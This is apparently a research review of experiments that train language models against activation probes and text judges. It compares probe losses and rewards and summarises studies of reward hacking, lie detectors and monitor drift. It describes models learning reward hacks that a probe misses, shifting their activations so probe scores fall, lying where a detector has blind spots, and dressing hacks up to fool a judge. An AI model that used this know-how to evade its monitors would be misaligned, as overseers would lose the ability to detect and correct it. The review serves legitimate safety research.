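| Model trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (base model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
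| Updated 16-part probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Frozen 16-part probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

Libon and colleagues take the results for updated probes as evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train on such signals. The results support a claim about refitted probes (level 2 of the monitoring scale) but not about the original probe (level 1). On the models trained with frozen probes, the frozen linear probe had stopped flagging harmful answers, even though a new probe did as well on them as on the models trained with updated probes.

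Refitting hides this failure because a refitted probe can adjust to any shift or rotation that leaves the classes linearly separable. The updated and retrained linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training but, as with ordinary further training, the angle alone doesn't show that the old probe failed. Fel and colleagues tested this directly by re-running the method and applying the old probe to the new model. The old probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64.

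The evidence that a refitted probe can still detect harmfulness is fairly strong. Libon and colleagues also tested new probes on data unrelated to the training or evaluation sets, which addresses the weakness Barrett and colleagues found in the tweet experiments. The AUROC for harmfulness on this data was 0.93 to 0.99, within 0.02 of the base models.

For honesty, the near-perfect scores come from lies that a model had been instructed to tell. On MASK, which the team used to measure the gain in honesty, new probes scored only 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.73 on the base model. Training lowered the scores only slightly, but the probes were already weak before it. A developer could not rely on them to catch the lies that remained.

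The new harmfulness probes may also have done well partly because they respond to alarming words, as did the probes that Tsatsos reused on successor models. One new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" when the team applied it to a harmless recipe for a "bomb" dish.

In a small experiment, *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* trained Llama 3.1 8B to make deception easier for a fixed linear probe to detect. The probe became better at detecting held-out examples of the role-played deception used in training, but worse at detecting deception prompted in other ways. Giving the adapters fewer parameters reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. The result comes from one model and an informal write-up, but it suggests that training through a fixed probe can narrow what the probe detects even when the model is not rewarded for evading it.

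## Probe scores as a loss and as a reward

Training can lower a probe's score by changing the text the model writes or by changing the activations it computes for the same text. Developers want the text to change, since changing only the activations may just make the probe inaccurate. The gradient of the score splits into one term for each kind of change, so a developer can drop the term that acts directly on activations and use the score only to reward or penalise what the model writes.

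### Splitting the gradient

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the answer $y$, and let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score on that answer. The score depends on the weights because the probe reads activations. The expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, s_\theta(y).$$

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Replacing $\nabla \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ turns both into averages over answers that the model itself writes:

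$$\nabla J = \underbrace{E\big[s_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{text term}} + \underbrace{E\big[\nabla s_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{activation term}}.$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this identity for any differentiable mix of random and deterministic steps. Fel and colleagues apply it to probe penalties. The text term makes low-scoring answers more likely. The activation term holds each answer fixed and changes the weights to lower its score.

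Suppose a model answers a request harmfully half the time, and the probe scores the harmful answer 2 and the harmless one −2. The expected score is 0. If the model writes the harmful answer only 40% of the time, the expected score drops to −0.4. If it still writes the harmful answer half the time but both scores fall by 0.4, the expected score is also −0.4. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, but only the first makes the model less harmful.

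The text term depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Training therefore has almost no signal when a probe gives almost the same score to everything the current model writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe's score to train a model that writes practice tasks, describes how this can happen even when the probe classifies held-out tasks well.

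A developer can drop the activation term by treating the score as a constant when computing the gradient. The score then acts as a probe reward. This makes training noisier because, as Schulman and colleagues note, estimates of the text term tend to vary more between samples than derivatives of the score do.

At the other extreme, the harmfulness loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* seems to use the activation term alone. Fel and colleagues describe it as keeping both terms, but the published loss contains no log-probability factor. This loss can still change the text, because later layers turn the altered activations into different words.

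### Why a probe reward does not freeze the probe

A probe should keep working when its score is used as a reward, because the update doesn't directly lower the score of a given answer. The activations still change, since the same weights produce both the activations and the text. But this change is closer to what happens in ordinary further training, where reused probes mostly kept working even though the concept's direction rotated.

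The situation is not quite the same if the probe reads the model being trained, because each round of scores then comes from activations that earlier updates have altered. If those changes happen to lower the scores of harmful answers, the reward stops discouraging such answers, and nothing in the training corrects the probe. A token's activation also depends on the text before it, so the text term can favour phrasings that lower the score without making the answer less harmful. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that ordinary reward penalties can shift activations so that a probe's scores fall.

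Part of this problem goes away if a frozen copy of the original model is run on each answer and the probe scores the copy's activations. The activation term is then zero, and a given answer keeps the same score throughout training. This protects the reward, but not a monitor that reads the trained model, whose activations can still drift. An operator could keep using the frozen copy for monitoring, but would have to run a second model.

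### Preference pairs and a penalty for toxicity

An early comparison almost completely separates the use of probe scores as a loss from their use as a reward. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that had not yet been safety-trained, to respond to toxic online comments. Each probe was a logistic regression on an answer's average activation at layer 20, fitted to 500 answers labelled by a text classifier.

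In one set of runs, the base model wrote five answers to each prompt. The team then trained with DPO, using the answer with the lowest probe score as the preferred one and the answer with the highest score as the rejected one. The probe read only the base model's activations before training, so there was no activation term. A control used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

In the other set, the team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the loss. Because the text came from a dataset, the loss had no text term, and training could lower the penalty only by changing activations.

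The table gives the share of toxic answers after training and the AUROC of three kinds of probe. The training probes supplied the training signal, the held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and the retrained probes were fitted afterwards. Before training, 22% to 23% of answers were toxic.

| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
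| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

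The probes used to choose the pairs still worked well afterwards, as the split gradient would suggest. The penalty lowered the training probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, and retraining restored it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order. A shift shared by all activations would have this effect, and training could easily produce one.

It is harder to explain why probes did worst when a text classifier chose the pairs, since that procedure has no activation term either. Wehner and Fritz propose that training on probe-chosen pairs favors keeping the features that the probe reads. The retrained probes may also have had too few toxic examples. If each again used about 500 answers, a toxicity rate of 11% would have left only about 55 toxic examples, half as many as before training. This shortage would also explain why the retrained probes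 did worse than the held-out ones, which would be odd if the cause were a change in the model.

These results come from one seed. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is too large to establish that the penalty reduced toxicity. Raising the penalty's weight by up to 1,000-fold didn't consistently help.

### Features as Rewards

In a larger project, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe rewards to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false claims as fact. Checking claims with web searches is too slow and expensive at every step of reinforcement learning, so they trained probes to imitate a fact-checker. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels using web search.

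The system works in four steps:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a further probe scores it. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.
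4. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which the original model gives in text.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At test time it wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest more accurate. The remaining 13 came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims.

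The reduction was 31% without inserting the corrections into the ongoing answer. The original model, without reinforcement learning, achieved about the same reduction when it used the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the headline reduction therefore comes from monitoring and correcting at test time.

The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as it did before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so its 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. Of ten standard benchmarks, only MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by more than one point, falling from 69.2 to 67.2. Scoring the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

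Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's, and the picks were about equally successful. This suggests the probes can be reused after training, but the result comes from one seed and tests only whether they can rank corrections. The monitoring probes, which the team hadn't used as rewards, caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations on the trained model. Without the same measurement on the original model, it is unclear whether training weakened them.

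Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't quite support that comparison, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, and the model being trained could not gain any reward by changing its own representations. Testing which change is easier requires a setup in which either one can increase the reward.

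### Countdown

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran such a test on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developers didn't intend. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. One file held the numbers, and a second file, which they had told the model not to open, held the target. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn to solve the puzzles without opening the forbidden file.

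The team lowered the reward of attempts on which a probe for forbidden file access gave a high score. They took each attempt's highest score on any token and standardised it within a group of 32 attempts at the same puzzle, which cancels any shift common to the whole group. They computed the score in three ways:

- from the current model, with gradients flowing through the score
- from the current model, as a reward only
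- from a separate, larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, that read the same text

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model peeked at the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts at first and in all of them after ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With any of the three probe-based penalties, peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without peeking. Discarding the attempts with peeking worked in only one of three seeds.

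The behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which the models had not trained on. Ordinary training on Countdown raised the rate of peeking at this file from 30% to 99%, while the models trained with probe penalties peeked in at most 0.4% of puzzles.

The choice between loss and reward hardly affected behaviour on Countdown, but it had a large effect on the probe. To measure this, the team ran each trained model on the same held-out attempts, all written by the base model, so any change in the scores came from the activations.

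When gradients flowed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 over 150 updates, averaged over three seeds. With the other methods it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every model.

The other methods' balanced accuracies of 0.87 to 0.90 are better than 0.57 but still mean at least five times as many errors as 0.98. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of each drop may be a shift in scores that a new threshold would correct. The published figures don't separate such a shift from a decline in how well the probe ranks examples.

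Training through the probe also turned the refitted probe's direction about 58 degrees from the original, while the other methods turned it 41 to 49 degrees. This difference is small compared with the difference in accuracy.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports that a probe used to filter a reasoning model's training examples did not degrade during training. The probe detects reasoning that a model writes for show after settling on an answer. On coding problems, its AUROC stayed at 1.000 throughout training, while such reasoning became less common. As in the sycophancy experiment, though, a perfect score may only mean that the test was easy.

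### Harmful answers

In Countdown, the task reward still specified what the model should do. Fel and colleagues then removed it and used the probe's score as the whole reward, with the models, data and KL penalty from Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiments. They compared Libon and colleagues' loss, which passes gradients through a refitted probe at layer 19, with a reward based on the difference of means between harmful and harmless answers. Each token's penalty included the scores of later tokens, with less weight on more distant ones, so that training could discourage the words that led up to a harmful passage.

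The table shows harmfulness on the ClearHarm prompts, the share of safe XSTest prompts the model answered, and the AUROC of the base model's original probe when reused. The team selected the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of general performance and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts. "M" stands for Mistral 7B and "L" for the abliterated Llama 3 8B.

| Training signal | Harmfulness, M / L | Safe prompts answered, M / L | Reused probe, M / L |
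| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.38 / 0.52 | 92% / 98% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Loss through a refitted probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward read from the current model | 0.01 / 0.02 | 80% / 80% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harmfulness more than the loss did, and they damaged the original probe less. DPO with a text judge barely affected the probe, which suggests that the poor probe scores Wehner and Fritz found after classifier-based DPO are not a general effect of such training.

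These rows compare different checkpoints and different readers. For a closer comparison, the team trained each version for 50 updates. Training with gradients through the probe caused the drop mentioned earlier, from an AUROC of 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted. When the same probe was used as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. A new linear probe also reached 0.84 to 0.86 on the models trained with gradients through the probe.

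Another control isolates the activation term. The team started with a loss that used scores from the frozen copy and reached the trained model through its token probabilities. They then added the original probe's hinge loss on the trained model's own activations. With this addition, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. Since nothing else changed, this is the best evidence that direct gradients cause the damage.

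The hinge loss may explain why the ranking got worse and not just the threshold. Once harmless answers score below −1, their loss is zero, so training keeps lowering only the scores of harmful answers, until the two groups overlap.

The team ran each setting with a single seed, but the pattern held across many settings. At every strength they tried, the original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 with gradients through the probe, and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen-copy reward.

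The frozen-copy reward turned Mistral's harmfulness direction by about 50 degrees, even though the model could not increase its reward by moving it. Training through the probe turned it by up to 62 degrees. After the 50-degree turn, the original probe's AUROC had fallen only from 0.87 to 0.84. It would have fallen to about 0.77 if the activations were spread equally in every direction, the probe lay along the difference of means, and that difference had kept its length. Much of the movement must therefore have been orthogonal to the probe's weights, as it was in the successor models that Tsatsos studied. The difference of means was a better reward than the fitted probes. On Llama, it reduced harmfulness on the prompts used for selection to 0.01, while the probes reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.27.

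At the selected checkpoints, models trained with the frozen-copy reward refused 14% to 20% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained through the probe. The selection rule capped refusals at 20%, so prompts not used for selection are a fairer test. On those prompts, Mistral answered 67% after training with the frozen-copy reward, down from 91% in the base model, and Llama answered 81%, down from 89%. After training through the probe, Mistral answered 91% and Llama answered 86%.

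The probe loss also has this problem. By the fiftieth update, the models trained through a refitted probe answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. They look better at the selected checkpoints because the selection rule picked an earlier stage or a weaker penalty, but the models were also more harmful there.

### Longer training

The gap between loss and reward widened with more training. After 400 updates through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so harmful answers usually scored lower than harmless ones. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.70, but an operator would need labelled examples to know to do that. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

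Moving an original probe to a different layer would not have helped much, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. The loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient passed through all the earlier layers.

Training through the probe also made the activations longer. Fel and colleagues excluded a token from training when its activation was more than twice as long as the base model's median activation. Excluded tokens don't contribute to the loss, so the loss could fall because tokens had crossed this threshold. Some of the damage in the long runs may depend on this rule.

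With the frozen-copy reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. The harmfulness score stayed at 0.01, but the text had deteriorated. Answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and were moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts.

The frozen copy had removed any reward for changing activations, so training could raise the score only by changing the text, and it produced text that scored well without being useful. Fel and colleagues conclude that a probe reward still needs a limit on the length of answers or on how far the model may drift from the original. Their runs already had a KL penalty, but it did not cover answers to harmful prompts.

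## When a detector used in training stops detecting

When a probe's score serves as a reward, training improves a model's behaviour only while the score tracks that behaviour. In experiments on Countdown and on harmful answers, probe rewards changed what the models did, and the original probe still largely worked. In Wong and colleagues' main experiment, however, most models kept exploiting a loophole while a probe penalised them for it, and their activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

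### Three environments with loopholes

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments. In the coding environment, the model could tamper with the tests that graded its programs. In the medical environment, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography environment, the reward weighted the number of facts twice as heavily as their accuracy. Nothing in the prompts or earlier training encouraged reward hacking, but without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in reward hacking. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

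Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. A coding answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and it lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, but no gradient flowed through the probe's score.

The main probe was a small nonlinear network trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. On a set of answers that included hacks from unmonitored runs, its AUROC was 0.84. At the threshold used in training, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of other answers. The team also tried a language model that judged the text as a monitor. The model being trained still hacked in most runs under either monitor, and after training against the probe it solved slightly fewer problems than it had at the start.

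### Existing errors first, shifted activations later

A model can evade a probe by writing answers that the probe would have misjudged from the beginning, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score.

To separate drift from errors the probe already had, the team ran the original model and the trained model on the same answers. Errors the probe makes on the original model's activations were there before training. Drift is the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 0.7 on the original model and 0.4 on the trained one, the drift is −0.3. With the coding probe's threshold of 0.48, the monitor would have flagged that answer before training but not after.

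In every run with a probe penalty, hacking first spread through cases the probe already misclassified. The activations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) and was concentrated at layer 22, which the probe read, with a little at layer 18 and none at layer 9. Scores from probes at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. Training with gradients through a probe had damaged many more layers.

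A more accurate probe stopped the hacking but didn't reliably prevent drift. The team trained this in-domain probe on hacks from three of the ten unmonitored coding runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.98. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a monitor, no model hacked and the drift was 0.0. With the other seven seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the ordinary probe.

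Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must closely match the hacks of a particular run to prevent drift completely. This is surprisingly sensitive to the order of the training problems, and the result with no drift comes from only three runs. Even if the result holds up, using such a probe would require first completing each training run without a monitor to collect examples, which the team considers too expensive for most large-scale training.

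False alarms can also cause drift. In one run with the ordinary probe and a low threshold, the model never hacked, but the probe falsely flagged about 60% of its answers at the start. By the end there were almost no alarms, and the drift had reached −0.2. When the team then tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs, its catch rate had fallen from 89% to 48%, a decline that couldn't be seen from the model's answers alone.

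### Why random errors do less harm

To find out how much a monitor's accuracy matters, the team built simulated monitors from the true labels by flipping a random share of them. The rewards show why a monitor with 90% accuracy can work. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. At the time hacking usually spreads, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points. With the penalties, the averages are

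$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 1.55 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest attempts earn more points. By the same calculation, hacking earns more under a monitor with 70% accuracy (1.4 points against 0.65), and the two earn the same at about 83% accuracy.

Suppose a real monitor also catches 90% of hacks, but the 10% it misses all share a recognisable style. The average hack still earns 0.8 points, but a hack in that style always earns 3.5 and any other hack earns 0.5. Training will favour the style until nearly all hacks have it, and the catch rate will fall from 90% towards zero. When the errors are random, every style earns 0.8 on average, so training favours no style over another.

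The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's coding ability at least as well as real probes and judges of the same or higher accuracy. Exploitable errors don't fully explain the ordinary probe's failure, though. It was 76% accurate but caught only 51% of hacks, so even before the model had adapted to the probe, a hack scored about 2.0 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.3. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy left almost the same margin in favour of hacking, so comparing it with the ordinary probe is reasonably fair.

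The judges' results are further evidence that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts the results of training against it. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, two larger open models, were both about 85% accurate on the same test answers. The small model solved 12.7% of problems after training against the Qwen judge and 19.4% after training against the GLM judge. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

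Different judges also shared errors. In three of the runs monitored by Qwen, Qwen's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges dropped by 30 to 34% on the same answers, although the model had never trained against them. A second judge may therefore add less protection than its separate test score suggests.

### Stronger penalties and dropped samples

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the score. They summarised these settings with a ratio, the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. When this ratio was low, the model learned to hack despite occasional penalties. Fewer runs hacked as the ratio rose (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted further down (−0.24).

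The link with drift is weak, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between runs. The clearest harm came at the extreme, with proportional penalties at twice the correctness reward, where 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed under a probe.

Screening, the alternative to a penalty, drops flagged answers from the update. A penalty makes flagged answers less likely than unflagged ones, which keeps giving the model information about what the probe detects, while a dropped answer gives it none. Screening with a probe produced no drift, but some models still learned to hack from the answers the probe missed. Those runs suggest that learning to hack doesn't shift the activations by itself.

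Even when the team used perfect labels to drop every answer that met their definition of a hack, hacking still emerged in four of ten seeds. The definition left out failed attempts to tamper with the tests and tampering alongside a correct solution. Training kept reinforcing those answers, and nothing discouraged the tampering itself. Filtering on Countdown had been similarly unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining screening with a low threshold, so that it also drops near misses.

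They also found that easier training problems reduce hacking, probably because honest solutions earn more reward. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, it hacked in every unmonitored run. When it could solve 49%, it hacked in only 60% of them. Doubling the training length on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

The team then tested these lessons in the other two environments by lowering the thresholds, using easier problems, and either screening with the probe or switching to a stronger judge. The table shows how the hacking rate changed compared with unmonitored training.

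| Environment | Improved probe | Improved judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical chat | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | −9 points | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, even though the probe's AUROC was only 0.65. The probe's threshold was low enough to catch 75% of hacks in testing, but it also flagged 48% of the other answers. Such a monitor would be useless as an alarm, but dropping half of the good answers lowered the model's performance by only 1.2 points. In the biographies, the probe caught 68% of hacks in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Removing the easier problems or the screening slightly improved the probe's result on them, so not every finding carried over to the biographies.

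### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also influence training through the labels. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which human labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a detector warns them. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts facts in the prompt. The lie detector was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples.

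Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers in the remaining examples. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. If the detector had flagged the lie, they preferred the truth 88% of the time, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study from the research organisation FAR.AI. Cundy and Gleave trained some models with DPO on these fixed pairs of answers and others with GRPO, where a reward model fitted to the labellers' choices scored new answers.

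Under GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it caught. The model lied in 93% of its answers when the detector caught 57% of lies, but in only 8% when it caught 95%. The drop came at a sensitivity of roughly 70 to 80%. Under DPO, lying rose gradually as sensitivity fell. A model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that no DPO model's rate exceeded 65%, the highest it found.

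Exploitable errors in the detector explain the GRPO result well. If the detector missed lies at random and caught more than about 38% of them, lies would win fewer than half of all comparisons, and a model would do better to tell the truth. GRPO models still lied in most answers when the detector caught 60 or 70% of lies, so they must have learned which lies it missed. A model can discover this pattern under GRPO because it generates many answers to each prompt. DPO provides one fixed pair per prompt, which makes the pattern much harder to find.

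Penalizing divergence from the reference model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.5 cut the GRPO model's rate of lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty had much less effect when the detector caught 91%. The reference model wasn't entirely honest, so a strong penalty could not be expected to eliminate lying. The team had fine-tuned that model on the preferred answers, and with a 68% detector about 31% of those would have been lies.

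Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed pairs, strongly penalizing the model for moving away from an honest model, and keeping a separate detector out of training. The 90% threshold may not carry over to larger models. Lying generally increased when GRPO used a more powerful reward model with access to the true rewards, which suggests that some of the honesty at high sensitivity came from the reward model failing to learn from the few undetected lies. A more capable reward model might need fewer examples to learn from them.

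The detector was still of some use on the deceptive models. Nearly all of one GRPO model's lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms. These scores come from the original model's activations, so they reflect only changes in the text, not any shift in the trained model's activations.

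### Why the reward experiments disagree

The same limit applies to the results of Prasad and colleagues, whose reward probes read a frozen copy of the model during training. Wong and colleagues' results do conflict with the runs in which Fel and colleagues also read the score from the model being trained, without gradients. In those runs, the original probes held up fairly well.

| | Coding | Countdown | Harmful answers |
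| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Detector | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe or difference of means | Linear probe or difference of means |
| Penalty | 3 points above a fixed threshold | Score relative to 32 attempts at the same puzzle | Score is the whole reward |
| Updates | 400 | 150 | 50 |
| Measure | Average change in score | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
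| Result for the original probe | −0.24 | 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | 0.87 to 0.84–0.86 |

Part of the conflict may arise because drift and AUROC measure different things. If all scores fall by the same amount, that counts as drift but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The low-threshold run fits this pattern closely. Its scores drifted by −0.2, and its catch rate fell from 89% to 48%. Raising the threshold by about as much on the untrained model, from the run's 0.29 to 0.48, has almost the same effect, lowering the catch rate from 88% to 51%. The probe may therefore have ranked answers as well as ever. This is only suggestive, because the average drift comes from the training answers and the catch rates come from stored hacks. Computing the AUROC on those stored hacks before and after training would show whether the ranking got worse.

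The original probe's balanced accuracy also fell on Countdown. The two teams' results may therefore differ mainly in how much a probe degrades when it is used only as a reward, and perhaps in whether its ranking also gets worse.

Penalty strength is a weaker explanation. Drift grew with strength in the coding runs, but in the harmfulness experiments the score was the entire reward, and the AUROC still fell by at most 0.03. But those runs lasted only 50 updates, while the coding models first learned to hack and then drifted over the first 200 steps. In longer harmfulness runs, the original probe still worked after 400 and 1,000 updates, but the reward came from a frozen copy of the model. An equally long run with the reward read from the current model would separate the effect of strength from that of duration. Fel and colleagues leave the effect of training length to future work.

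How long the penalty lasts may matter more than its size. On Countdown, the forbidden behaviour almost disappeared within ten updates, and the penalty was designed to shrink when all attempts at a puzzle earned similar rewards. Pressure on the probe would therefore have fallen as the model learned to solve nearly every puzzle honestly. In the coding runs, either hacks or false alarms kept triggering the full penalty. This difference would explain why drift could occur without any hacking, but neither team has tested the explanation by holding the alarm rate constant.

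The studies also differ in the type of probe they used, and the effect of this difference is untested. The in-domain probe started with an AUROC of 0.98, yet its scores drifted by −0.32 on new seeds, so poor accuracy can't be the whole reason for the drift. But that probe was nonlinear too, while Fel and colleagues used linear ones. Training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same hacks, then using each as a penalty in the same environment, would show whether the nonlinear probe's extra flexibility makes it easier to evade.

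It is also unclear how a reward produces drift near the monitored layer when its gradient contains no term that lowers the probe's score on a fixed text. The features the probe reads may also help the model produce the flagged text. Making that text less likely would then weaken those features and lower the probe's score as a side effect. If so, a stronger KL penalty might limit the drift. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default, although the two aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ. Cundy and Gleave showed that a stronger penalty can keep the text more honest, but they didn't measure its effect on the trained model's activations.

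## Whether probes should be kept out of training

Because training against a probe can weaken it, some writers on AI safety think developers should never do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued this in a March 2025 essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had expressed the same worry in 2022, writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Mowshowitz's rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced the output or on the technique used to analyse that method. The rule covers probes as well as monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

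The argument needs three premises:

- Training a model against a detector makes the detector worse.
- The developer can't replace the weakened detector with one that works.
- The lost oversight is worth more than the improvement in behaviour.

A complete ban on using probes in training is justified only if all three premises hold in every case. For example, if a developer could easily fit a new probe after training, damage to the old one would hardly matter.

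### Whether training wears out the detector

Training on a probe's score tends to weaken the probe, but how much depends on the method. Backpropagating through the score badly weakened the original probe, while using the score as a reward weakened it less, and sometimes hardly at all.

Detectors that read text also become less effective when a model is trained against them. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model based on its written reasoning could leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning harder to interpret. In Wong and colleagues' own coding runs, the judge read only final answers, and the model learned to make its hacks look more legitimate. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks from unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks from runs with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature had a correlation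 of only −0.03 with the judge's accuracy on hacks, so neither explains by itself why the judge failed. Still, a developer who follows the rule and trains only on outputs can make the detector that reads those outputs less effective.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of that study, had argued in February 2026 that researchers should investigate training on activations instead of treating it as taboo. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Nanda thinks experiments should settle whether a proxy based on activations fails worse than one based on text.

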